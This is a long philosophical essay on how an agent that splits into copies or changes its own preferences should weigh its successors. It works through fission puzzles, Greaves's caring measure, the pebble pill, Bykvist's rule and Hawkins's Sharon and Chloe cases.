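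Suppose ten copies of an agent will appear in ten minutes and disappear in twenty, and the agent can have a treat now or a slightly larger one in ten minutes. The copies get nothing either way, so they shouldn't affect its decision. But if the agent averages pleasure over all the selves that exist at the time, the later treat counts for only an eleventh as much, and it will take the smaller treat now. To avoid this, it has to count each self's pleasure in full and add them up. Dividing the weight among the selves would distort the agent's timing in the same way.

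A reader responds with an example in which an agent chooses between one chocolate bar now, two in ten minutes and three in twenty. If ten copies of the agent also exist at the ten-minute mark and each gets two bars, summing over all eleven selves gives that option 22 bars, so it beats the three bars. An agent that sums would even pay to create copies that ate a bar and then merged back into it. The reader would rather have two bars than one bar and a million such copies.

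The author agrees that the result is counter-intuitive, and compares the assumptions to ideals that an artificial agent might follow but a human couldn't. The assumptions prevent reversals, but leave the agent willing to exchange its life worth 60 for a hundred lives worth 2 each. An agent can always want more happy copies without valuing a particular number of copies for its own sake.

### Does an identical copy add anything?

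The million chocolate-eaters seem worthless partly because they all have the same experience. Kent imagines that we can repeatedly emulate the rest of a terminally ill woman's life on a computer, in isolated runs that follow exactly the same course. Kent distinguishes "replication futility", the view that the repeats add nothing, from "replication inferiority", the weaker view that they add less than the lives of different people would.

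The weaker view protects our agent only if the value of repeats declines quickly enough. If each identical life counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, a hundred lives worth 2 are together worth just under 20, and the agent keeps its single life worth 60. At 97 per cent, they are worth about 63, and the agent splits.

The agent could also avoid the discount by making its copies slightly different. Kent considers an AI whose task is to create as many valuable lives as possible. If exact repeats add no value but slight variations do, the AI will find the life that is easiest to emulate and produce endless small variations on it. Kent argues that near-identical lives need a discount too, because changing the shade of one pixel in someone's visual field shouldn't turn a worthless repeat into a valuable new life. That requires a measure of how similar two lives are, and Kent worries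 that some measures would imply that existing people with similar lives count for less.

In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, the computer engineer Wei Dai uses a thought experiment to test how much exact copies are worth. In it, you learn that you live in one of a hundred identical simulations, which the owners can no longer afford to run. They can keep one for certain, or gamble on a 1 per cent chance of keeping all hundred and otherwise lose them all. Both options preserve one simulation on average, but Dai prefers to keep one for certain and expects most people to agree.

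This case separates two rules that agreed about the hundred lives worth 2. If each simulation is worth v, the sum ranks keeping one for certain equally with a 1 per cent chance of keeping a hundred, because both have an expected value of v. A divided weight that fixes each simulation's share at a hundredth also ranks them equally, at v/100 each. But if a world with no simulations scores 0, the average ranks keeping one for certain higher, because it values that option at v and the gamble at v/100. A rule that counts identical lives once also ranks the certain option higher.

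One reader supposes that somebody else is running another fifty copies, which are certain to continue, and the gamble then seems less alarming. But if identical lives count only once, it shouldn't matter even if the owners shut down all hundred simulations. Dai sees a similar danger in the idea that copies of us may exist in other quantum branches or possible worlds. Hearing about these copies doesn't make us indifferent to dying, and Dai has no theory of why not. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a forum post, still linked to the essay in November 2025.

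It is harder to believe that extra identical copies count for nothing when the copies are in pain. A reader of Dai's essay quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who finds it implausible that torturing someone would be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. It would also be strange for an agent expecting a hundred identical successors in agony to feel no relief on learning that there would be only one.

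### People who already overlap

So far, we have counted more selves after an agent splits than before. Lewis instead holds that the people who will separate have existed all along. He treats a person as a series of stages, each of which is the person at one time. The stages must all bear relation R to one another, and the series must not be part of a longer one that meets this condition. When an agent splits in two, each stage before the split therefore belongs to two such series, and so to two people. In ordinary life we count these two people as one while they overlap, because they share all their parts at that time.

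In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan combine this account with the moral view that we should maximise total or average well-being. They measure well-being per person rather than per stage.

In the main example, six people appear to be sharing a cherry pie. The first sixth of the pie gives a person 32 units of enjoyment, and each further sixth gives half as much as the one before, so a whole pie gives 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 63. One of the six announces that doctors will divide her into a hundred people next week. On Lewis's account, a hundred overlapping people are already sitting in her chair, so there are 105 at the table.

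| | Equal slices | She eats the whole pie |
|---|---|---|
| Total enjoyment | 105 × 32 = 3,360 | 100 × 63 = 6,300 |
| Average enjoyment | 32 | 60 |

By either measure, the other five should give her their slices. (The paper gives averages of 16 and 29.52, which don't follow from its premises, but its conclusion is the same.) The hundred don't need to benefit after the split, because each of them enjoys the pie today.

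The case resembles Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more utility from resources than anyone else that utilitarians should give it everything. The difference is that here one mouthful of pie counts a hundred times, even though nobody enjoys pie unusually much.

#### From morality to self-interest

Briggs and Nolan are concerned with what we owe to people in general, so the unfairness to the other five has no direct equivalent in a self-interested decision. But an agent that plans to split still has to weigh its own pleasures before the split against those of its successors. Suppose it can have 10 units of pleasure today or give 500 units to one of its hundred successors next week. If it adds up the pleasure of everyone it overlaps with, today's pleasure counts a hundred times, for a total of 1,000, which exceeds the 500. If it counts each pleasure once, it should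 choose the 500 for its successor.

For a fixed number of successors, adding up the pleasures of overlapping people leads to the same choices as dividing the weight equally among successors. With equal division among 100 successors, today's pleasure is worth 10, and one successor's pleasure of 500 is worth 500/100 = 5. Both methods make a pleasure before the split count a hundred times as much as an equal pleasure for one successor.

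The methods differ when the agent can choose how many successors to have. Briggs and Nolan imagine a patient with a week to live after a happy life. A machine could split her into two successors, but both would be in pain for that week. Suppose her life so far is worth 60, a final week without the machine would add nothing, and the pain would subtract 29 for each successor. Each of the two overlapping people would have a life worth 31, for a total of 62. An agent that added up the value of each person's life would have to use the machine, even though each person would be worse off than she would be without it.

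The gain comes entirely from counting the happy past twice. If we count stages instead, the past contributes 60 once and the two painful weeks subtract 58, leaving 2. If we divide the weight between the two future selves, the split scores 31. An agent using either method would reject the split.

#### Methuselah

Lewis also described Methuselah, who lives for 969 years and whose psychology changes gradually, taking 137 years to be completely replaced. If relation R holds only between stages less than 137 years apart, every stretch of 137 years is a different person. Methuselah's stage on his 300th birthday is then part of a great many people, and of infinitely many if time is infinitely divisible.

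The total value of infinitely many good lives is already infinite, so a free birthday cake can't increase it. We could still recommend the cake because it benefits some of these people and harms none. But suppose it gives 10 units of pleasure tonight and indigestion worth −20 tomorrow morning. Some people will cease to exist overnight and get only the pleasure, while others will come into existence after the cake is eaten and get only the indigestion. A rule that recommends an option only if it makes nobody worse off then gives no answer.

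We can average over infinitely many people if we can measure what proportion of them each outcome affects. But two ordinary guests, Bill and Ted, would make up a proportion of zero. Maximising the average would therefore justify years of misery for them in a mine to get a diamond that gave Methuselah a little pleasure.

Bill and Ted's problem is about morality, but Methuselah's is about whether eating the cake is in his own interest. The answer differs among the people who currently share his body. An agent whose values drift gradually over centuries would have the same problem whenever it planned for the next day.

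#### Ways out

Briggs and Nolan think Lewis's method of counting overlapping people as one won't solve these problems, because it works only for a single moment and we want to improve the world across all times. They find it more promising to measure the well-being of stages. The main objection to this is that the order of events seems to matter. A life that rises from poverty to contentment seems better than one with the same moments in reverse, although a simple sum over stages gives both the same total. They reply that the intuition may be mistaken, or that a stage's well-being may depend partly on other stages. Someone could also reject overlapping people or accept the strange results.

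Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, uses fission and extremely long lives to argue that almost any account of personal identity, including Lewis's, makes identity depend implausibly on outside facts. In the pie example, how many people sit in a chair today depends on an operation next week. Kowalczyk argues that nothing morally important could depend on such facts, so identity isn't morally important. This supports counting stages, but doesn't settle whether to sum or average them.

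### When copies compete

Whatever rule an agent uses before it splits, its successors may use a different one. The discussion of Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* gives an example. You are about to be copied, and one of the two selves will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, you want it to choose the 2 units. Summing the two selves' pleasure favours that choice by 2 to 1, and averaging it or dividing your weight equally between them favours it by 1 to ½. But if the self that chooses cares only about its own pleasure, it will take the 1 unit.

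If both selves received this offer, each would take 1 unit for itself when they could have had 2 each. The original therefore has a reason to change its values before it is copied, so that its successors will care about each other.

Neither self has learned anything the original didn't know, except which self it is. Armstrong explains such conflicts by comparing copies to two nationalists from different countries, who both say "my country, right or wrong" but support opposite sides. Similarly, two copies can share the principle "everything to me" and disagree about who should get everything.

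Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent. Its utility could depend on its own perceptions, as in the copying case. It could have a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the individual it should care about. Or it could start out caring about everyone, then stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observations. The third kind of agent would stop caring about its copy as soon as the two saw different things.

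The fixed utility function would avoid the conflict if its description covered both successors. But people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains, so Dai suspects that human selfishness began in one of the other two ways. A person who wanted stable values could freeze them now. But if changing one's values in response to observations was a mistake, undoing the changes might seem better, and someone who undid all of them would no longer be selfish. Dai doesn't decide between these options.

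If an agent fixes its values before splitting, its successors can inherit a rule that counts them both, whereas successors that each fix their own values afterwards become permanent rivals. Binding the successors in advance is easier to defend than binding the drifting agent was, at least when both successors will receive the same offer, because each then does better than it would by choosing selfishly.

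### Quantum branches

According to the Everett or "many-worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum measurement happens in some branch of the universe. Anyone who performs a measurement therefore has successors who see different results. Greaves (2003) argues in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* that people in this situation shouldn't feel uncertain about what will happen, because they know that all the outcomes will occur. They still need to decide how much to care about each successor.

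Greaves imagines being asked to sign a form before a measurement. If she signs, one successor will get chocolate and the other will have to eat olives, which she hates. If she doesn't, neither will eat anything. Suppose chocolate is worth 1, nothing 0 and olives −1. If the successor with the chocolate has weight w and the other has weight 1 − w, signing is worth w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1, so she should sign if w is more than a half.

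In Greaves's proposal, these weights form a "caring measure". Each successor's weight is proportional to the squared amplitude of its branch, which physicists ordinarily interpret as the probability of the outcome. This is a divided weight with unequal shares. A person who believes she will have many successors therefore chooses as she would if she believed that only one of the outcomes would happen, each having the probability given by its branch.

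Greaves argues that equal shares, which might seem fairer because all the successors are equally real, would require a definite number of branches, and there isn't one. Branches separate gradually, and a slightly different way of dividing them can greatly change how many contain a given outcome while hardly affecting their total squared amplitude. This objection also rules out summing over branches or taking a simple average. We can count a hundred copies on a hundred computers, so the objection doesn't apply to them, but they have no amplitudes to determine their shares.

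Greaves accepts that the squared-amplitude rule can't be proved from premises that every rational person must grant, but thinks workable alternatives are very hard to find. *One world versus many* (2009) suggests one based on what successors remember. For example, if one experiment split someone three ways and a second split one of those three in two, each successor who recalls both experiments could have a weight of 1/6, and each who recalls only the first could have 1/3. The suggested reply for Everettians is that successors' possible states of mind may be no easier to count than branches.

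Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, objects to adding up weighted utilities at all. He imagines that a shark bites off his leg and a clinic offers him a replacement. He then learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up without it. Price would accept a small risk to himself for a new leg, but he is much less happy to get one at a twin's expense, even if the twin will be in a branch with very low weight.

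When an agent splits, one of its successors will certainly suffer the bad outcome, whereas in an ordinary gamble that outcome probably won't happen. Suppose a successor with a weight of 0.01 will lose 1,000 units so that successors with the remaining weight can gain 11 each. The weighted gain is 10.89 and the weighted loss is 10, so the trade is worthwhile under the caring measure. Sums and averages have the same problem, because small gains for many selves can outweigh a disaster for one. Price suggests that a reasonable person might instead set a baseline and refuse to let any successor fall below it merely to give the others a modest benefit.

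## Can fixed limits protect values that weights do not?

Unlike a weight, Price's baseline rules out letting any successor fall below the line, however much the others would gain. An agent that can change its own values might adopt a similar limit, such as refusing to count certain desires at all, so that making a pill stronger would not make it more tempting. But people also lose old values when they grow up, have children or recover from an illness, and a limit that blocks the pebble pill may block these changes too.

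### Desires that the choice creates

One proposal is to give a choice no credit for satisfying desires that it creates. Dorsey's later theory of prudence includes a rule like this. In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, St. Jules bases a similar rule on the principle that we should treat others as they would have us treat them.

The argument uses a variation on Arneson's pill that would make him abandon Sam, his friends and his career to spend his days happily reading about science. Suppose he doesn't want to take it. If we force him to, he will approve afterwards, but we aren't treating him as he wants while we are forcing him. If we leave him alone, we treat him as he wants throughout, because the self who would have welcomed the pill never exists.

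Some philosophers think we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create happy people, since nobody is worse off if we don't. St. Jules applies the same idea to desires. On this view, satisfying a desire that someone already has is good, but giving someone a new desire and then satisfying it is neutral. The pebble-carrier's desire therefore adds nothing. Both pills score 5, as would a pill whose user rated its life at a million, so the agent keeps its current life, which is worth 60.

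We still have to decide which desires the choice creates. If only the agent's present desires count, the woman who is about to develop an aversion to mangoes should stock up on them. It is better to count every desire that will exist whatever the agent chooses, which includes her aversion. This rule protects agents from desires they would give themselves, but not from desires that others impose on them. If the novelist can't prevent someone from rewiring her brain tonight, her desire to burn her book will exist whatever she does, so it counts in full.

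New desires can also go unsatisfied, and it would be strange to ignore this when considering a pill that caused a permanent craving for something its user could never have. We could let created desires count against a choice if they would be frustrated, but never for it if they would be satisfied. Many people take a similar view of creating people, thinking it bad to create a miserable person but not good to create a happy one. This rule gives the right answer for Steven, the depressed man in Fargo. Drug W would give him a frustrated desire for warm weather, which counts against taking it, while the satisfied desire for cold weather that Drug C would give him doesn't count either way.

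However, this version would be unfair to parents. If becoming a parent creates satisfied desires worth 90 and frustrated ones worth 10, only the frustrated ones would count. We could fix this by letting the satisfactions cancel the frustrations, without letting the total rise above zero.

Even then, the love a parent will feel never counts in favour of having a child. Pettigrew writes that he has struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt. He has watched friends become parents and come to value time with their children above time with their friends. If someone now prefers to keep his free evenings, the fact that he would later prefer time with his child gives him no reason to adopt.

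The rule does allow changes that serve an existing desire. When Pettigrew told his brother that he might learn to like broccoli, his brother asked why he would want to, since he would then eat it, and he hates it. The reply is funny because the brother already wants to enjoy his food, and liking broccoli would help. For the same reason, the rule can't protect someone who already cares more about their total satisfaction than about their particular attachments. St. Jules accepts that such a person may take the pill.

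St. Jules also considers a hybrid view that lets created desires justify a change only if the gain is large enough. If the later life had to score at least 500 more than the unchanged one, the agent would refuse the ordinary pill, which adds 40, but take the stronger one, which adds 940. St. Jules rejects the hybrid because it still lets us impose new attitudes on people.

### Values that come first

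An agent could instead rank some of its present values above everything else, comparing its options by those values first and considering later utility only to break ties. If Arneson put his marriage first, he would refuse any pill that ended it, whatever else the pill offered.

This kind of priority makes tiny risks decisive. Arneson would have to turn down a cure for his chronic pain if it had a one-in-a-billion chance of harming his marriage. His preferences also wouldn't fit on an ordinary utility scale. Such a scale relies on finding gambles that he likes exactly as much as a sure outcome, but he would reject any gamble that risked his marriage, however slightly.

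We could replace strict priority with a floor. For example, the agent might accept a change only if its new life would score at least 50 by its present values. This rule would block both pebble pills. But the agent would accept a life that scored 50 by its present values and 61 by its later ones, and reject one that scored 49 and 10,000. Nothing about the number 50 justifies treating these lives so differently. The agent would also need some way to make each later self measure the floor by the original values, or a series of small changes could lower it.

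The agent must also choose which values to protect. Giving all of them strict priority would leave it hardly able to change, but if it picks only a few, it may pick the wrong ones. If Blandine had put her musical career above everything else at eighteen, she would have had to avoid physics in case it interested her.

### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about what they prefer. Pettigrew gives the example of Giang, who values seriousness in everything and regards joking with friends as a waste of time. He doesn't want to give up his seriousness, but he would like to value it slightly less and frivolity slightly more. His friend Gail has the balance he wants, and he is sure that spending time with her would change him.

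Pettigrew calls the proposal that we defer to such preferences the Utility of Utility Solution, and notes that Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested something close to it in 2006. Someone's first-order utilities measure how much they value different ways the world might be, and their second-order utilities measure how much they value having different first-order utilities. On this proposal, Giang should spend time with Gail because it would give him the first-order utilities he wants.

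In the simplest version, an agent picks whichever available values it would most like to have. Most people would not want to care only about a pebble, so they would refuse the pill at any strength. In another version, the agent weights each set of values by how much it wants to have them, then maximises the weighted sum. Suppose it gives its present values a weight of 1 and the pebble-carrier's 0.05, and that the pebble-carrier would score a life without its pebble at 0. The unchanged life scores 60. The stronger pill scores 5 + 50 = 55, so the agent refuses it. But a pill that the later self would score at 10,000 scores 5 + 500 = 505, so the agent takes it. This version has the same weakness as any other positive, fixed weight.

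One of Pettigrew's two objections to the solution is that second-order preferences can change too. Someone may now prefer to be childless and be happy with that preference, but if he became a parent, he would prefer parenthood and be happy with that. We could ask which second-order preferences he would prefer to have, but those third-order preferences might also change, and so on. An agent can stop the regress by using only its current second-order preferences. It would then refuse a pill that made it glad to want only a pebble, but it would again be judging by its present values and would still need to justify giving them priority.

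Pettigrew also objects that the solution gives second-order preferences too much authority. Suppose someone believes that it is colder than 15°C but denies that it is colder than 30°C. Consistency requires him to change one of these beliefs but doesn't determine which. Similarly, someone who enjoys reality television but wishes he preferred Handel could work on his musical taste or stop being ashamed of watching television. Pettigrew sees no principled reason why the wish should always take priority. It might come from snobbery, and the person might even hate himself for that.

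This objection seems right about the general rule, but Giang can still treat his wish as one of the things he values. It may be strong enough to justify seeing more of Gail.

### Approval before and after

Approval after a change is poor evidence that the change was a good idea. Pettigrew imagines Deborah, who wants a baby and has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk, but she will have a different child. She should obviously wait, even though once she had the first child, she would love that child and be glad she hadn't waited.

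Pettigrew explains that when Deborah imagines being glad, she uses the same later self to score both outcomes. She should instead compare how much she would value each child if she had that child. These utilities are equal, so her present preference for the healthier child breaks the tie. What she owes her child may be a stronger reason than this preference, but the example still shows that her later gladness proves little.

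A stricter limit would require an agent to approve of a change both before and after it. This limit blocks the pill at any strength because the agent doesn't approve of it beforehand. Requiring only later approval wouldn't block the pill, because the pebble-carrier approves of it, and whoever designs a pill can make its users glad they took it. But the requirement to approve afterwards would prevent changes that the agent wants now and would later regret.

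The limit can also leave an agent with no acceptable option. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. She would regret either choice, so the limit can guide her only if it treats staying as she is as the default. It would then count against writing the novel.

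### Desires worth having

The limits so far depend on whose desires count and when. A limit could instead depend on whether the desires are worth having. Arneson's original pill suggests such a limit, because it would leave him wanting things like sermons and television. Forrester's test of whether a desire is fitting is one way to judge this. If a desire for a pebble is completely unfitting, the pebble-carrier's great satisfaction counts for nothing.

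This is compatible with the idea that a person's own attitudes matter. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes "endorsement theories", on which a good life combines something objectively worthwhile with the person's own approval. On these theories, a worthwhile career does little for someone who hates it, and a worthless life isn't made much better by the person's approval.

The standard would also allow a good deal of growth. A child can acquire an interest in mathematics, or a reluctant parent can come to love a child, and the new satisfactions count in full. But it does less to protect particular attachments. In St. Jules's version, the pill gives him a passion for science instead of Arneson's television and sermons. Knowledge is a plausible objective good, so the standard may favour leaving Sam to pursue it. If marriage and knowledge are both worthwhile, he needs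 some further reason to keep his marriage.

Excluding worthless desires is also not enough. A pill could make someone want knowledge a hundred times as strongly without making knowledge any more worthwhile. To resist the pill's effect, the standard must determine how much each desire deserves to count, as well as whether it counts. That brings the standard closer to the One True Utility Solution, which Pettigrew rejected because it required too many objective facts.

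Baumann (2018) argues in *What Will Be Best for Me?* that we bring back the original problem if we try to keep the standard modest by letting it vary between people, so that music is better for some and physics for others. If what is good for someone depends on what she is like, and her choice will change that, we again have to decide which version of her to consult.

### Bykvist's rule

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, asks what a prudent person should do when every option will change her preferences. In his main example, you know that if you marry, you will prefer to be single, and if you stay single, you will prefer to be married. He answers that you should judge each life only by the attitudes you would have while living it.

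His later paper represents the problem as a grid. We can apply one of its sets of figures to the marriage case:

| | Score for married life | Score for single life |
|---|---|---|
| Your attitudes if you marry | −2 | 0 |
| Your attitudes if you stay single | 8 | 6 |

Whether you marry or stay single, you will give the other life a higher score. Bykvist therefore compares only the scores that each possible self gives to the life it leads. You would slightly dislike being married and quite like being single, so by this rule you should stay single, even though you would then prefer to be married.

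Pettigrew gives an example that makes this less strange. A laboratory offers you a choice of two meals, each with a pill. The first meal is lemon sorbet, and its pill makes you love sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The second is chocolate ice cream, and its pill makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less. You will prefer chocolate either way, but you should obviously choose the sorbet, because you will love it.

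Bykvist also rejects subtracting something from the scores for regret, because that would count the regret twice. The scores measure people's attitudes to their whole lives, so if a man regrets never writing a book, his score already reflects that regret.

On the diagonal, the unchanged life scores 60 and the pebble-carrier's life scores 100, so Bykvist's rule appears to recommend the pill. The rule does block one way of raising the score, in which someone without a headache acquires a strong desire not to have one, a desire that is already satisfied. Bykvist argues that people usually dislike headaches but feel neutral about not having them, so the absence of a headache adds nothing to their well-being. But the pebble-carrier feels positively about its pebble, so this argument doesn't rule out the pill.

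Bykvist doesn't offer the rule as a complete theory. He assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same within each possible life, and he leaves conflicts over time and the creation of new desires for later. He also assumes that all the desires in the grid are rational, autonomous and authentic. If a pill-induced desire isn't authentic, it doesn't belong in the grid, but then the pill is blocked by the authenticity requirement rather than by the diagonal. Bykvist has since written about attitudes that change during a life. Moreno objects to his solution, arguing that well-being at a time isn't a single concept and that we should separate several questions about it.

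Baumann doubts that we can compare the numbers on the diagonal at all. He imagines Simone, who is deciding whether to have a child and expects to be glad of whichever choice she makes. To compare the two possible Simones, we need to know how satisfied each would be with her whole life. But each would measure her satisfaction against a different range of options and by her own standards of happiness. Baumann concludes that in many of life's biggest decisions, neither option is better for the person and there is no rational choice to make.

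Bykvist thinks such comparisons are commonplace, since we understand what it means to say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He adds that even without them, we can still rank a life someone would like above one she would dislike. This would settle the marriage case but not the pebble pill case, because both selves like their lives. The rule would then neither recommend the pill nor forbid it. Arneson draws a similar conclusion about a friend who swallows his pill by accident, for whom we should be "neither glad nor sad", which would leave us without a reason to stop him from taking it.

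### Sharon and Chloe

*Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change* (Hawkins, 2019) gives the best example of a change that many of these limits would wrongly prevent. Sharon is a talented painter who has repeated episodes of major depression. They stop her from working and damage her relationships, but she has come to accept them as inseparable from her creativity. A medication would end the episodes, but it would also subtly change her personality, and she would give up painting.

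Sharon doesn't want the medication. She thinks it would make her shallow, and she is right that she would lose her interest in an artistic career. But she would find other work just as fulfilling, form lasting relationships and look back on the change as an excellent choice. Hawkins expects most readers to agree that taking the medication would be good for her.

She calls her explanation the future-based reasons view. What is good for Sharon later depends on what she and her world are like then, not on what she wants now. Sharon has most reason to choose the possible future with the greatest overall well-being, even if she finds it unattractive now.

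However, this view also seems to recommend the "magnificent alteration". In this case, Chloe has a fairly good life with some long-standing problems. A scientist offers to erase her memories, beliefs and values and give her a personality that is ideal for happiness and success. Her later life would be much better than any she could have as she is. Yet Hawkins shares the common intuition that the alteration couldn't be best for Chloe.

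Like Williams, Hawkins thinks it would make sense for Chloe to fear any pain that came after the procedure, so she rejects the reply that Chloe wouldn't survive it. Chloe might survive as a different self, with new values and a new life story, but so might Sharon. Sharon would stop caring about most of what now matters to her, and she might have to admit that she was never as deep as she thought. Theories of the self don't specify how much change makes someone a different self, so they can't be relied on to distinguish the two cases.

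Hawkins finds it more promising to look at what people lose by starting again. Someone who changes radically may lose her friends, career and interests before she finds new ones. Suppose rebuilding a life takes ten years, those years are worth nothing, and each later year is worth 80, compared with 60 for each year without the change. With T years left, the change is worthwhile only if 80(T − 10) is more than 60T, so T must be more than 40. This would explain why starting again makes more sense for someone young, or for someone like Sharon who has less to lose.

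Transition costs don't protect against the pebble pill, however, because the pebble-carrier gets a pebble at once and needs nothing else. Hawkins makes a similar point about simple hedonism, on which someone could avoid most of the costs by turning to easily available pleasures. To make the costs large, she has to assign value directly to engaging work and lasting relationships. The pebble-carrier's life would then be poor because it contains neither. This is in effect an objective standard, with transition costs added. Hawkins acknowledges that she hasn't entirely solved the problem, since Chloe's gains could still be large enough to outweigh the costs.

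### When changing a preference serves it

A simple ban on changing basic values would also rule out changes that those values support. In *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, MacIntosh (1992) discusses a nuclear power that wants to minimise harm to everyone. An enemy will attack unless it believes that the country would retaliate. But retaliating after an attack would only cause more harm, so the enemy knows that a country that still wanted to minimise harm wouldn't do it. The country's wish to minimise harm therefore gives it a reason to start wanting to retaliate if attacked.

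MacIntosh argues that the country's leader should come to want retaliation for its own sake. Suppose an attack would cause 100 units of harm and retaliation another 50, and that the new preference would reduce the chance of an attack from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Expected harm would fall from 50 to 1.5. The leader adopts the new preference because of his old preference for less harm, but he would keep it even if it failed to prevent an attack, and would then prefer to retaliate.

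He can limit the damage by choosing the new preference carefully. Some enemies might attack no matter what he wanted, so a desire to retaliate against them would achieve nothing. MacIntosh therefore recommends a preference for retaliating only against attackers whom the threat could have deterred.

The example shows the difference between protecting what an agent values and protecting the agent's desire for it. A leader who gave absolute priority to minimising harm would have to adopt the new preference, while one who gave absolute priority to keeping his desire to minimise harm would have to refuse it. A sensible limit would usually protect the things an agent cares about. But some attachments are harder to divide this way, since Arneson may want Sam to be happy and also want to go on loving him.

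### Can we trust an agent with deep changes to itself?

In these examples, we know exactly what each change would do, but a real agent has to predict it, and its predictions are likely to be least accurate for the deepest changes. Hawkins thinks this helps explain why people are generally suspicious of radical change, although it doesn't show that a change with known benefits would be bad. A crude limit might therefore be a useful precaution even if it sometimes gave the wrong answer.

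The agent may also be a poor judge of its own case. Sharon values her present self too highly to see what she would gain, while someone who had already taken the pebble pill would recommend it to everyone. An outside adviser might see more clearly than either, but letting the adviser decide could mean overriding the person's consent, and St. Jules points out that respecting consent tends to prevent mistakes and preserve trust. Even if the medication would be good for Sharon, it might be wrong to force her to take it.

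### Comparing the limits

| Limit | Does it block the pebble pill? | Does it allow growth? | Does it avoid arbitrary thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give no credit for created desires | Yes, at any strength | Only if the change serves desires the agent has or will have anyway | Yes, but the hybrid version needs one |
| Put some present values first | Yes, if the pill harms them | Only if the change doesn't harm them | A strict ranking does, but a floor doesn't |
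| Follow second-order preferences | Yes, in the simple version | Yes for Giang, no for Sharon | Yes |
| Require approval before and after | Yes, at any strength | Yes for Giang, no for Sharon | Yes |
| Count only worthwhile desires | Yes, if wanting a pebble counts for nothing | Yes, including Sharon's recovery | No, unless worth has natural dividing lines |
| Bykvist's rule | No, if we can compare the scores | Yes | Yes |

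Sharon's medication and the pebble pill both look bad to the agent beforehand and good afterwards. A limit based only on who approves, and when, must therefore allow both or block both. To distinguish them, we have to consider what the lives contain. Sharon would leave illness and isolation for a life with work and love, which the pebble-carrier would give up for a pebble.

That still leaves Arneson's passion for science, which is worthwhile but would mean losing Sam. We could protect him by requiring a person's approval before any radical change, except when their present life is going badly. He could then keep Sam, Chloe could refuse the magnificent alteration, and it would be prudent for Sharon to take the medication. But "badly" is a matter of degree. If Sharon's depressions came once a decade instead of every year, we would have to decide whether her life was still bad enough for the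 exception to apply.
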